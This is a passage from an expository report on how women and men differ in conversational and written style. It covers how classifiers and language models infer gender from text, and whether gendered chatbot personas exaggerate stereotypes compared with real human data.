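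A second explanation is that women and men speak differently because of their situation, especially their status. People in authority tend to talk more than their subordinates, and men have had more power than women in most institutions. If this explanation is right, the differences should be largest when women and men talk to each other.

Leaper and Ayres used these predictions to compare the two explanations and found some support for each. Men's lead in amount of talk was larger in mixed groups, as the status explanation predicts, but the differences in affiliative and assertive speech were larger in same-gender groups, as the socialisation explanation predicts.

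The figures for tentative language are some evidence against Lakoff's view that hedging expresses subordination. If it did, women should have differed from men most in mixed company, but the difference was slightly larger in same-gender groups (0.37) than in mixed ones (0.21). The two figures did not differ significantly, however, and only five samples were of same-gender groups. Leaper and Robnett conclude that tentative language more likely shows sensitivity to the other person, as when a tag question invites a reply. They add that both readings could be right, because people with less power have more reason to pay attention to others.

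Comparing same-gender with mixed-gender conversations is a less decisive test than it appears. Leaper and Ayres warn that researchers compare people from separate conversations in same-gender studies, but people within the same conversation in mixed-gender ones. In a ten-minute mixed-gender conversation, each extra minute one person talks leaves the other a minute less, so a difference in talking time will look larger whatever caused it. But people also tend to match each other's manner, which would shrink a difference in affiliative speech in mixed pairs even if status had produced it. The effects of familiarity and task are better evidence that situations matter, because they don't depend on this comparison.

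Gender differences in conversational style are small on average and change direction with the task, and some have shrunk over time. Women's lead in affiliative speech fell from 0.20 in studies published up to 1985 to 0.06 in later ones, and men's lead in assertive speech fell from 0.18 to 0.04. Tentative language is an exception, with no significant change between older and newer studies. Overall, these findings are evidence against the strong form of the biological explanation, in which inborn differences account for much of how women and men talk. If that were true, substantial differences should appear in most situations and in every decade.

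A strong biological explanation also doesn't fit the daily word counts well. Tidwell and colleagues argue that a difference present in the brain from early life should already be large in adolescence, and that one which appears when the brain matures should last into old age. The recordings show neither pattern. A hormonal explanation is more plausible, because Schultheiss and colleagues (2021) found that women wrote longer stories than men (*d* = 0.31, from 11,528 people) and linked this to the hormone estradiol. But a hormonal effect should last from puberty to menopause, and the recordings show little difference at ages 18 to 24. Another theory holds that women respond to stress by seeking company. Tidwell and colleagues tested this with stress ratings from 966 people and found that stress made practically no difference to the gap.

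Tidwell and colleagues suggest childcare as a possible reason why women talk more than men at ages 25 to 64. Women do more of it, and people talk a lot to children. Childcare fits this age range better than hormones do. It also fits the two samples Leaper and Ayres found of parents with their children, in which mothers talked more than fathers on average. However, Tidwell and colleagues could not test this explanation because they did not analyse whom people were talking to. Their data give some reason to doubt that women in middle life talk more simply because they grew up with more traditional gender roles. People over 65 grew up with even more traditional ones, yet women in that group spoke no more than men.

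These studies don't rule out the weak biological explanation, in which small inborn tendencies combine with experience and give way to circumstances, because none of them could separate it from socialisation. The evidence supports the view that people learn habits associated with their gender and use them more in some situations than others. A designer who wants a realistic female character therefore needs to know whom the character is talking to and about what, which a one-line persona often leaves out.

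### Who and what the studies leave out

The participants were a narrow group. In the research on amount of talk, 54 of the 70 samples were of undergraduates and 50 were of strangers. Tidwell and colleagues covered a much wider range of ages, but their data came from only four countries: the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. They translated some participants' speech into English before counting the words. They also excluded three people who did not identify as women or men, because the study was repeating a comparison between those two groups. Gender roles vary between cultures, so the averages may not apply to speakers of Polish, Urdu or Chinese, for whom designers have also built gendered chatbots.

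Tidwell and colleagues estimate that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 300 each year between 2005 and 2018. They suspect that messaging has replaced some talk, but they can't show this with their data. Women and men may also have moved different kinds of conversation to their phones.

Someone typing to a chatbot is alone with a partner that has no body and often no stated gender, and usually wants help with a practical task. This resembles the laboratory studies in some respects, because the partner there was a stranger and the task was impersonal, and those studies often found larger differences. In other respects it resembles the emails about restaurants, which showed no difference. We can't tell from the averages for human conversation which comparison is closer.

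## Why software can guess gender from text when the differences are small

Someone who guessed speakers' gender from their hedging alone would be right about 55% of the time, given an average difference of 0.23 in tentative language. Yet Chen and colleagues trained software that scored 0.85 out of 1 at guessing gender from Weibo replies, and other researchers have had similar success with tweets. Supporters of modelling gender can cite the classifiers as evidence that women and men talk differently, while critics can point to the effect sizes and argue that they hardly do. Both sets of numbers can be right because a classifier combines hundreds or thousands of speech habits.

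### How weak cues add up

Suppose women average 0.2 standard deviations more exclamation marks than men. The midpoint between the two averages is 0.1 standard deviations from each, so someone who guessed "woman" for anyone above it would be right with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%.

Now suppose there are 100 such habits and a classifier adds up each person's scores. The gap between the average woman's total and the average man's is 100 × 0.2 = 20. The spread of the totals grows more slowly, because a person who scores high on some habits will score low on others. If the habits are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √100, or 10. The two groups' totals therefore differ by 20 / 10 = 2 standard deviations. In general, the combined difference *D* and the accuracy are

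*D* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) and accuracy = Φ(*D*/2).

For 100 cues of 0.2, *D* is 2 and the accuracy is 84%, although no single cue does better than 54%.

The formula assumes equal numbers of women and men, bell curves of equal width, and habits that are unrelated among people of the same gender. The last assumption is the least realistic. Someone who types "!!!" probably also types "yayyy" and a row of hearts, so the second and third cues add little to the first. The table shows the effect of a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of cues.

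| Cues of *d* = 0.2 | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 400 | 98% | 62% |

With that slight correlation, accuracy levels off at about 62% however many cues the classifier uses. Real classifiers do much better, so they probably use some cues that are stronger than 0.2 or that are barely correlated with each other.

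### Twenty replies at a time

The 0.85 is an F1 score, which reflects both how often the classifier is right when it names a gender and what share of the people of that gender it finds. Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier, and all scored 0.85, including the simplest, which counted words and ignored their order.

Each input was a bundle of 20 replies, as in the tests of their generator. Zheng and colleagues had used this method because many replies contain no sign of the speaker's gender. The replies in a bundle came from random speakers of the same gender, not from one person, so the score measures how well software can tell 20 replies by women from 20 replies by men.

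The formula for adding cues gives a rough estimate of how accurately software could guess gender from one reply. If 0.85 is treated as accuracy, *D*/2 must be 1.04, so *D* is 2.07 for all twenty replies together. If the replies are independent and equally informative, each would contribute 2.07 / √20, or 0.46. Accuracy from a single reply would then be Φ(0.23), or about 59%.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the evidence in each reply follows a bell curve and that the classifier combines it perfectly. Zheng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt these assumptions. Their best gender classifier was right 90.6% of the time with 20 replies. By the same formula, it should have reached about 97% with 40, but they found that using more than 20 replies added less than one percentage point.

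A few replies may also contain most of the evidence. If 6% of replies revealed the speaker's gender ("my wife says hi") and the rest revealed nothing, software would still be about 85% accurate on bundles of 20 replies, but only 53% accurate on a single reply.

Research on single comments points to similarly low figures. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used simple classifiers to predict facts about Reddit users from more than a million comments. Gender was the easiest to predict, with a score about 0.25 higher than always guessing the more common gender would get. In a balanced sample, that guess would score 0.33 on their measure, which would put the classifiers at about 0.59. This figure is approximate because not all the samples were balanced, and it may be too high because they had already selected the most promising forums.

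### Phones, pop idols and punctuation

To find out which words mattered, Chen and colleagues deleted one word at a time from bundles that the word-counting classifier had judged correctly. They listed a word as telltale if its removal repeatedly changed the classifier's answer or sharply lowered its confidence.

The words that suggested a male writer included "Huawei", "Apple", "America", "Taiwan", "game" and "wife". Those that suggested a female writer included the names of two young pop idols, "teleplay", "make-up" and "skirt". These words show what people were writing about, and they reflect who was using Weibo in 2018, when the researchers collected the data and most users were young. A classifier that depends on them would do worse with middle-aged women, or with anyone once the idols go out of fashion.

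Some of the items that helped identify gender were stylistic. Commas and full stops pointed to men, while strings such as "~~" and "!!!!" pointed to women, as did the word for "I", which Chinese speakers can often leave out. Chen and colleagues suggest that men on Weibo may omit it more, but say this needs further research.

They then tested how much the classifier depended on these words. They used its four-way version, which also guessed the listener's gender, and deleted one category's telltale words from the test bundles. After the deletion, the share of bundles it recognised fell from 77% to 7% for men replying to men, and from 74% to zero for women replying to women.

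Chen and colleagues chose the words because deleting them changed the classifier's answers, so a collapse was to be expected. They also didn't retrain the classifier on the shortened texts, so it could not learn other cues. The deleted words included both phone brands and punctuation, so the test cannot separate topic from style. A better test would delete the words for brands, idols and make-up, keep the punctuation and pronouns, and train a new classifier on what remained. Chen and colleagues' generator was trained on the same kind of replies, so its "female" label could reflect an interest in make-up as much as a way of talking.

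### Is it topic or style?

*Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) describes Susan Herring and John Paolillo's study of blogs. The study at first seemed to confirm that women use more "involved" language, such as "I" and "you", and men more "informational" language. But women more often wrote diaries, while men more often wrote blogs that linked to other sites and commented on them. When Herring and Paolillo compared women and men who wrote the same kind of blog, the differences disappeared.

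Rewriting a text provides another test, because it changes the wording but keeps most of the content. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict the author's gender from 710 texts from the US Congress. The classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.694, against 0.495 for random guessing. After language models rewrote the texts, the score fell to 0.623, so the classifiers kept about two-thirds of their advantage over chance. Some of the remaining signal may have been style, since a light rewrite can leave sentence patterns in place. The rewriting also made the classifiers guess "male" more often, which fits the earlier evidence that supposedly neutral English can lean masculine.

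Some of the strongest cues are statements about the writer's life. In *Blog Data Showdown*, Sinshaw, He and colleagues (2025) reached 78% accuracy on blog posts. In some experiments they gave the software an extra signal for phrases such as "my wife", which suggested a man, and "my husband" or "my boyfriend", which suggested a woman. This usually raised accuracy by up to one percentage point. Such phrases reveal little about how people talk, and they mislead the software about people in same-sex relationships.

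Topic is less useful for guessing gender when everyone is writing about the same one. Agarwalla and Sayer's classifiers did not do especially well in forums about feminism, where the researchers had expected gender to be easy to guess. The classifiers did better in finance forums, where people described their circumstances and sometimes wrote things like "I'm a single male".

No test will separate topic from style completely. Bamman and colleagues point out that "basketball", "bball" and "hoops" name the same subject in different styles. But a chatbot designer can at least avoid mistaking obvious differences in topic for differences in style. If a classifier recognises women by their mentions of skirts and pop idols, that is no reason for a chatbot to start a reply about a job interview with "aww".

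### Many ways to write like a woman

Bamman and colleagues collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 people in the United States and inferred each person's gender from their first name. An ordinary classifier using the 10,000 most common words and symbols identified the gender of about 88% of the people correctly, compared with about 56% for always guessing "man". Women used about 40% more emoticons and abbreviations such as "omg", and men mentioned about 30% more names of people, teams and products.

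They then ignored gender and had software sort the authors into 20 clusters according to the words they used. Of the 17 clusters with at least 100 members, 14 were at least 60% female or 60% male, so gender clearly had something to do with how people wrote. But several clusters reversed the overall pattern:

- In a cluster that was 90% female, typical words included "hubs" (for husband), "recipe" and "fabric". Its members used more standard dictionary words than men did on average, although women overall used fewer.
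- In another cluster, 63% female, people used 1.8 emoticons and abbreviations per 100 words. The average for all men was 3.0 and for all women 4.3.
- A cluster that was 74% male used 6.0 per 100 words, well above the women's average. Its vocabulary included features of African-American English.
- Men swore more than women overall, but the members of a mostly male cluster of software developers swore less than the average woman.

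Women in the politics and sports clusters also mentioned more names than the average man. Bamman and colleagues conclude that men probably mention more names than women because more of them have hobbies and jobs that involve many names, not because men in general prefer to be informative.

The clusters help explain how a classifier can be accurate without finding a single female style. It can learn to treat "recipe" and a sideways smiley each as evidence that the writer is a woman, even if few women use both. In the arithmetic above, all women shared the same small tendencies, but on Twitter different groups of women had different habits, some of which were rare among other women.

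The mostly female clusters contained 1,242 men, and the mostly male ones contained 1,052 women. These exceptions may not be just noise, because Bamman and colleagues found that people whose writing was less typical of their gender also had a smaller share of contacts of that gender. On average, 58% of a woman's regular contacts on Twitter were women. The figure was 77% among the tenth of women whose writing the classifier found most typically female, and 40% among the tenth it found least typical. For men, the share of male contacts was 78% in the most typical group and 49% in the least typical.

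Bamman and colleagues interpret this as people adapting their language to their audience, which fits the evidence on accommodation. But a woman who loves basketball may tweet about it and also meet more men through it, without adjusting her style to anyone. The study can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the classifier's mistakes follow a social pattern, and a chatbot that relied on one like it would tend to misjudge women who spend much of their time talking to men.

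### What language models infer now

A current language model can guess a writer's gender without special training. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their gender, age, religion or family role, then asked the open model Llama-3.3-70B to infer each user's gender from the rest.

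The model scored a weighted F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for always guessing "man". It guessed correctly for 76% of users, while always guessing "man" would have been correct for 66%. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. When explaining its guesses, it often treated questions about Linux, software engineering or finance as signs that the user was a man. A woman who asks ChatGPT about code could therefore get replies designed for men, even if the system was never given any gender labels.

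When the model settled on the correct gender, it had often done so from the first 5% of a person's history. For women, the median was 20%. The model may have seemed quicker with men partly because it usually guessed "man". Zaman and Garimella think more advanced models might infer more.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a model's reasoning about a Reddit user's gender. The model treated "buddies" and "city boys" as signs of a man. It did the same with the user's apparent role as treasurer of a canoe club, on the grounds that men are often thought to fill that role. It treated the user's "we" and "us" as seemingly less masculine. These cues are as much stereotypes about men as evidence of how men write, though a stereotype can still produce a correct guess.

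| Study | What the software read for each guess | Score | Score without reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20 Weibo replies by different people | F1 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Bamman and colleagues | one person's tweets, about 640 on average | 88% | 56% |
| Sinshaw and colleagues | one blog post | 78% | 52% |
| Zaman and Garimella | one person's ChatGPT history | F1 0.76 | 0.52 |
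| Sourati and colleagues | one text from the US Congress | F1 0.69 | 0.50 |

The scores are not directly comparable because the measures, languages and amounts of text differ. All of them come from writing, while most of the effect sizes in the previous section came from speech. *SPARC* (2026) notes that the main datasets for testing whether models can infer personal attributes consist of social media text, which leaves transcribed speech unexplored.

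The newest models can sometimes identify who wrote a text, not just which groups the writer belongs to. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments by very active users, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the right username for 69% of them. A model that recognizes the writer could infer the writer's gender from what they have said elsewhere, without relying on how women or men write. This works only for people who have published a lot online, since accuracy depended on how much of their writing the model had probably seen in training.

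### Why a good guess about gender is a poor guide to style

Accurate guesses show that a text contains information about gender, but not where that information is. TalkTuner's probe predicted users' gender from a model's internal activations with 94% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that software given only short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations did about as well, scoring 0.92 to 0.98 across gender and three other attributes. The probe's accuracy therefore can't establish that the model forms its own representation of the user, because the wording alone would be enough to make the predictions. The experiments in which researchers changed the activations and got different answers are better evidence that it does.

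Software that can accurately guess gender from style still cannot easily predict style from gender. In the example with 100 independent cues, a classifier using all of them is right 84% of the time. But if a designer knows only that Emma is a woman, the best estimate for each of her habits is just 0.1 standard deviations from the overall average. She might use slightly more exclamation marks than most people, but she could easily use fewer. The Twitter clusters make the problem worse, because the designer would also have to decide whether "female" meant the women who wrote about recipes in standard English or the women who filled their tweets with smileys.

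These differences can also be hard for people to notice. Bamman and colleagues cite research in which software guessed the gender of Twitter users more accurately than human judges did. They add that many of the differences they found would be difficult to spot without counting. A chatbot that used exclamation marks as often as women actually do might not sound feminine to anyone.

A gender label inferred from a user's messages can't contain more information about that user than the messages do, and it reduces them to one of two categories. A chatbot that has enough of a user's writing to guess that she is a woman can instead respond directly to her writing habits.

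## Do models exaggerate when told to sound like a woman or a man?

Readers may not notice the real differences between women's and men's writing, so a designer who wants users to recognise Emma as a woman has a reason to give her more exclamation marks than most women use. A language model told to play a woman may also overuse them by default. If models do this, gendered personas are much harder to defend as realistic, and the worry that chatbots teach people stereotypes becomes more serious. Critics often call such personas caricatures. They may be right, but showing this requires comparing the personas with real women and men, which most researchers have not done.

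### How to measure exaggeration

Researchers could express the comparison as a ratio. For any habit they can count, it is

exaggeration ratio = (female persona's average − male persona's average) / (women's average − men's average).

The model reproduces the human gap at a ratio of 1, exaggerates it above 1, understates it between 0 and 1, and reverses it below 0.

Suppose a company asks 200 women and 200 men to reply to the same messages from strangers. The women average 24 exclamation marks per 100 replies and the men average 20. A model answering the same messages averages 40 when told to be a woman and 12 when told to be a man. The model's gap is 28 and the human gap is 4, so the ratio is 7.

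The gap between women and men and the gap between a model's female and male voices have to be measured on the same task, because human differences, such as men's lead in amount of talk, depend so much on the situation. The same model could seem to exaggerate or understate gender differences depending on which task the human figure came from.

The ratio should also use raw counts, not effect sizes. In the example, suppose the counts for individual women and men have a standard deviation of 20, so the human *d* is 4 / 20 = 0.2. If the model's replies vary less, with a standard deviation of 7, its *d* is 28 / 7 = 4. That is 20 times the human figure, although the gap is only seven times as large. The extra increase comes from the model's lack of variety, which is a separate fault.

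The ratio isn't useful when women and men hardly differ. Leaper and Ayres found no difference in how often women and men gave orders, so the ratio would be enormous or undefined even if a male persona gave only slightly more orders than a female one. Subtracting the human gap from the model's gap works better in such cases. In the example, the model's gap is larger by 24 exclamation marks per 100 replies.

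### What people heard in three-minute chats

Fadaei and colleagues measured how masculine or feminine models seem to the people who talk to them. They preregistered their design and ran the experiment in October 2026. Each of the 1,060 participants had five three-minute chats with one of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5). The gender instruction and the topic (sports, relationships, commuting or nothing in particular) varied randomly from chat to chat. Participants knew they were talking to AI and were not allowed to ask about its gender. After each chat they rated their partner from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine") and explained why.

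The researchers kept 5,264 chats. The instructions used the same scale as the ratings, so the two are easy to compare.

| Instruction to the model | Value on the scale | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 | 1.30 |
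| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 | 1.49 |

The ratings rose at every step, so the models could sound recognisably masculine or feminine without examples to copy. But the averages covered only 2.51 points of a six-point range. The largest increase, 0.79, was between "neither" and "slightly feminine". "Neither" averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Women rated the models as a little more masculine than men did at the middle settings, but the two groups largely agreed about the extremes.

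Perceived masculinity also depended on the topic. Under masculine instructions, people found chats about sports the most masculine and chats about relationships the least, with the other two conditions in between. These differences mostly faded at the feminine end of the scale. If a designer sets a persona to "slightly masculine", users will therefore perceive it differently depending on what they talk about.

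The bunched ratings are weak evidence that models understate gender, because averages on a scale with two ends tend to bunch whatever the model does. Someone who misjudges a "very feminine" chat can only err in one direction. If seven people in ten rated a chat 5 and three rated it 2, the average would be 4.1, even though most of them found it clearly feminine. The actual "very feminine" chats had a median rating of 5 and an average of 4.27. Fadaei and colleagues add that people may understand "very" differently, and that some participants seemed reluctant to endorse a stereotype.

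It is no safer to conclude that the models exaggerated. The ratings for the two extreme settings differ by about 1.7 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for height, people would rate a random "very feminine" chat as more feminine than a random "very masculine" one roughly 89% of the time. Even for the two "slightly" settings, the figure is about 74%. These gaps are much larger than the human differences in single habits, but a rating combines many cues, as a classifier does, and some of those cues are about topic. A fair comparison would use ratings of real women and men after similar chats. The researchers could have collected this missing half of the ratio by including some people among the chat partners.

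The prompt also specified "very feminine-coded language" and instructed the model to let this shape its tone, wording and style consistently. A model that correctly followed these instructions would sound more feminine than the average woman. To test for exaggeration, researchers need a persona that doesn't call for an extreme, such as "a woman".

Participants reported that some models with feminine settings called them "sweetie" or "darling" within the first three minutes of conversation. One participant described a Mistral model set to "very masculine" as a "gym bro", and another described a Claude model set to "moderately feminine" as "like a teen girl". A model set to "neither" reminded one non-binary participant of a soccer mom. Each of these descriptions fits a particular kind of man or woman, often of a particular age. The Twitter clusters showed that women write in many ways, and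 a model that sounds like a gym bro when set to be masculine reflects only a small group of men.

A ratio for a single habit could miss this kind of distortion, because a reply that sounds like a gym bro might still use an average number of exclamation marks. The comments also suggest that a single word can make a reply sound gendered. GPT-5.5 seemed more restrained than the other models in its interjections and punctuation, but one participant rated it "slightly feminine" because it said "honey". Fadaei and colleagues chose these comments as illustrations and did not count how often the models used pet names, so we don't know how common words like "sweetie" were.

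### When the listener's gender changes

In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) varied the gender of a message's recipient, not its sender. They gave 13 language models pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as a request for a message asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. Llama 3.3's message to a brother about learning a language together began "Hey bro" and mentioned careers and a new skill, while its message to a sister mentioned quality time and an exciting journey.

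A second model, GPT-4o, compared the two messages in each pair on 19 qualities, such as directness, affection and appeals to emotion. It gave each quality a score from −3 to 3, where a positive score meant that the first message had more of it. Because such judges can favour whichever text comes first, the researchers had it score every pair again in the opposite order. They then computed

(first score − second score) / 2.

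For example, if the comparison scored 2 for affection when the message to a woman came first and −1 when the order was reversed, the final score would be (2 − (−1)) / 2 = 1.5, meaning the message to the woman was rated more affectionate.

All the models wrote differently to women and men. Messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, and messages to men more direct and focused on getting something done. GPT-5 showed a larger total gap than GPT-4.1, so the gap was not always smaller in newer models.

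This is good evidence that gender words move models in a stereotyped direction, but it doesn't show that models exaggerate, because nobody asked people to write the same messages for comparison. People also adjust to their listeners, as the men who hedged about makeup did when they expected a woman to read their email. Someone who specifies "my female coworker" may also seem to be hinting that her gender matters. The experiment also differs from *It's How You Ask*, which varied the wording of the user's own request.

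### When the persona has a personality

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) told six models to play a male or female worker in India, in one of 50 occupations, and write a short work document such as a lesson plan, report or letter. Most of the personas also had a personality trait, such as agreeableness, openness to experience or psychopathy. The models wrote 23,400 texts, half in English and half in Hindi.

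To score a text, the researchers converted each sentence into a vector and compared it with two reference points. One was the average of many short phrases built from stereotypically male words, such as "decisive" and "dominates". The other used stereotypically female words, such as "empathetic" and "supports". The score was

similarity to the male reference − similarity to the female reference.

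Each text then received the score of its most extreme sentence. A text with sentences scoring 0.02, 0.01 and −0.05 would score −0.05 and count as leaning female, although the other two sentences leaned slightly male.

As expected, the label "male" moved texts towards the male reference and "female" moved them towards the female one, though "male" had the larger effect. Several personality traits moved the scores more than gender did. Machiavellian and psychopathic personas produced more stereotypically male language, while openness and emotionality had the opposite effect. Personality mattered more in English than in Hindi, where texts without a personality already leaned further towards male language in five of the six models.

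Puzzlingly, agreeableness also shifted texts towards the male side, even though Kumar and colleagues describe the female reference as including words like "cooperative", so the score may reflect something besides gender. To check the score, they had three people judge 100 pairs of texts. The majority found the version with a personality more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi ones, which supports the score as a rough measure of stereotyping.

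However, the experiment compares the personas' writing with a list of stereotypes, not with texts by real Indian teachers or carpenters. A female persona that often wrote "supports" could be exaggerating, or could be writing much as women in that job do. The prompt also required the document to fully reflect the persona's thoughts, emotions and worldview, which few people aim for when they write a lesson plan. The experiment is more useful as a warning to designers about the adjectives they put in persona prompts. In "You are Emma, a cheerful 28-year-old woman", the word "cheerful" may affect Emma's style more than "woman" does.

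### Models compared with real Wikipedia editors

Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki-Talkie*, came closest to measuring both halves of the ratio. They collected discussions in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian from the pages where Wikipedia's volunteers argue about how to edit an article, along with what the volunteers had written about themselves on their user pages. They gave four models the start of a discussion and had them write the next comment in the role of the editor who really wrote it. They could then compare each model's comments with the real ones.

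They tested several ways of describing the editor. In one, they told the model only that it was playing a Wikipedia editor. In another, they gave it a profile with details such as gender, age and profession, and in a third, they gave it five to 20 of the editor's earlier comments. A separate model labelled what each comment did, such as asking for a change, promising to make one, reporting a finished one or expressing a negative attitude.

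For two of the models, in English and French, the researchers compared the errors for women and men. For each kind of comment, call the human share *H*, the model's share *A*, and the error *H* − *A*. Some rearranging shows how the error relates to exaggeration:

model's gender gap = human gender gap − (error for women − error for men).

If the errors for women and men are equal, the last part is zero and the model's gap matches the human one. Suppose 20% of women's comments and 18% of men's contain a request, while the model's figures are 34% and 32%. The model makes requests far too often in both roles, but its gap is still two percentage points, so its exaggeration ratio is 1.

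Fucci and colleagues found that the models made similar errors in the roles of women and men. In both, they made too many requests and promises and expressed too little negativity. Telling the models the editor's gender in a profile neither increased nor reduced the gender differences, so on this evidence the models did not exaggerate them.

That result is reassuring, but it covers a narrow case. The English sample included only 83 women and 296 men, and the French sample 61 women and 250 men. The labels record only what a comment does, so a model could have called another editor "sweetie" without changing them. There may also have been little to exaggerate, because the errors followed the same pattern when the models had no information about the editor. This suggests that the discussion itself explained most of what women and men did. Each profile also included many details besides gender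 and came with a specific disagreement about an article, whereas the models in the chat experiment were told to let gender shape every message and often had little else to go on.

### Earlier dialogue models amplified their data

Before today's chatbots, researchers had already found that models magnified gender imbalances. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) studied LIGHT, a collection of conversations that paid online workers wrote while playing characters in a fantasy adventure game. LIGHT had about 1.6 times as many male characters as female ones. Many of the women were described mainly in relation to men, such as a farmer's wife who helps Farmer Bob every day. Of the gendered words in the dialogue, such as "king", "she" or "father", 73% were male.

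A model trained on these conversations favored male words even more than the people who wrote them. Where the human reply contained female words and no male ones, 78% of the gendered words in the model's own replies were male. In one exchange it wrote, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Swapping words.** They copied every conversation that contained gendered words and exchanged each word for its counterpart, so "grandmother" became "grandfather". This is cheap but can produce ungrammatical sentences.
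- **Collecting better data.** Workers rewrote existing personas for the other gender and invented new female characters, such as an adventurer. Others then wrote 507 new conversations, with instructions to assume that women and men were equal in this world. Even when asked for diverse characters, the workers invented three times as many men as women, so the researchers discarded the new men.
- **Training with a control label.** They marked every reply in the training data according to whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither. The model learned what each mark meant, and a designer could later choose one.

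The table gives the share of male words among all the gendered words in the replies.

| | Where people used only female words | Where people used both |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 0% | 50.7% |
| Original model | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Swapped words | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| New characters and conversations | 72.1% | 86.5% |
| Control label | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| All three remedies | 7.1% | 50.9% |

The new conversations had little effect on their own, probably because they added only about 6% to the data. The control label worked best, but it had an advantage in the comparison. During the test, the researchers gave the model the label of the real human reply, which indicated whether to use male or female words. A designer has no such reply and must choose the setting.

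When the control label was set to avoid gendered words, people found it harder to guess the gender of the model with all three remedies than the gender of the original model, but found both models equally engaging. This matters for designers who fear that removing gender will make a chatbot dull. Unlike most later studies, the experiment also included human replies to the same messages. But it measured which gender the characters talked about, not how female and male characters talked, so it doesn't show whether the model exaggerated either style.

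### From marked personas to caricature

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe themselves as members of various groups, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They searched 2,700 descriptions for words that distinguished one group from others. For women these included "delicate", "petite", "beauty" and "grace", and for men "beard", "jawline", "muscular" and "sports". Nearly all the distinguishing words were positive or neutral, so a filter for insults would have missed them.

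Linguists call something "marked" when people mention it because it departs from an assumed default. English speakers often say "a female surgeon" but seldom "a male surgeon". Cheng and colleagues argue that models similarly treat white people and men as the default and define other people by how they differ from it. GPT-3.5, for example, used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women. Although the word sounds complimentary, using it this way implies that independence is worth remarking on in a woman.

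Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with ones that earlier researchers had collected from real people, and the models' contained more stereotypes. But that comparison covered only Black and white people. For gender, they compared the models' descriptions of women with the models' descriptions of men, so we again lack the human figure needed to calculate the exaggeration ratio. The texts are also self-descriptions, many of them about appearance, which people seldom describe in conversation.

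*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes defining a caricature as a portrayal that is recognisable as a particular group and exaggerates what marks that group at the expense of the subject under discussion. In the paper's example, GPT-4 discussed computers and electronics when writing as "a person", but wrote mainly about identity and activism when given the same topic as "a nonbinary person".

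To test whether a persona was recognisable, they trained a classifier to tell its answers from those of "a person". To measure exaggeration, they drew a line in the space of text vectors from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and found where the answers fell along it. If *x* is the position of the persona's answers about the topic, the score is

(*x* − position of "a person" on the topic) / (position of the persona with no topic − position of "a person" on the topic).

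With positions of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, the score would be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5, halfway between discussing computers and just performing the persona. Scores were high for political groups, racial minorities, and broad, uncontroversial topics. When the topic is vague, the model probably fills more of its answer with the persona, so a companion app that tells a model to be a woman and "chat informally" may make caricature more likely.

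This score measures exaggeration relative to the model's default portrayal of "a person". It can detect when a response focuses on the persona at the expense of the topic, but it doesn't measure realism. A persona with a high or low score may or may not resemble real people.

### Text about women and text by women

The most likely reason models produce stereotyped personas is that they learn the word "woman" mostly from text about women. A woman who posts advice about a broken boiler seldom mentions her gender. A model can learn from her post how people explain boilers, but it can't connect her style with her gender without labels like those in PersonalDialog. When told to be a woman, the model imitates texts that do mention women, which women or men may have written.

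Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, made this argument and tested it with 3,200 people in the United States. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered as members of each group. The researchers removed explicit identity words such as "woman" and measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of the group's real members or to the outsiders' imitations.

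If models learn mainly from text about a group rather than by its members, their answers should resemble outsiders' imitations of that group, and sometimes they did. On political questions such as immigration, the researchers made 48 comparisons for women, using six measures, two questions and four models. In 26 of them, the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations than to women's own answers. For non-binary people, the number was 32. On questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the pattern was consistent across the models for non-binary people, white people and people with impaired vision, but less so for women. On narrower tasks, such as rewriting a sentence more positively, the persona made hardly any difference.

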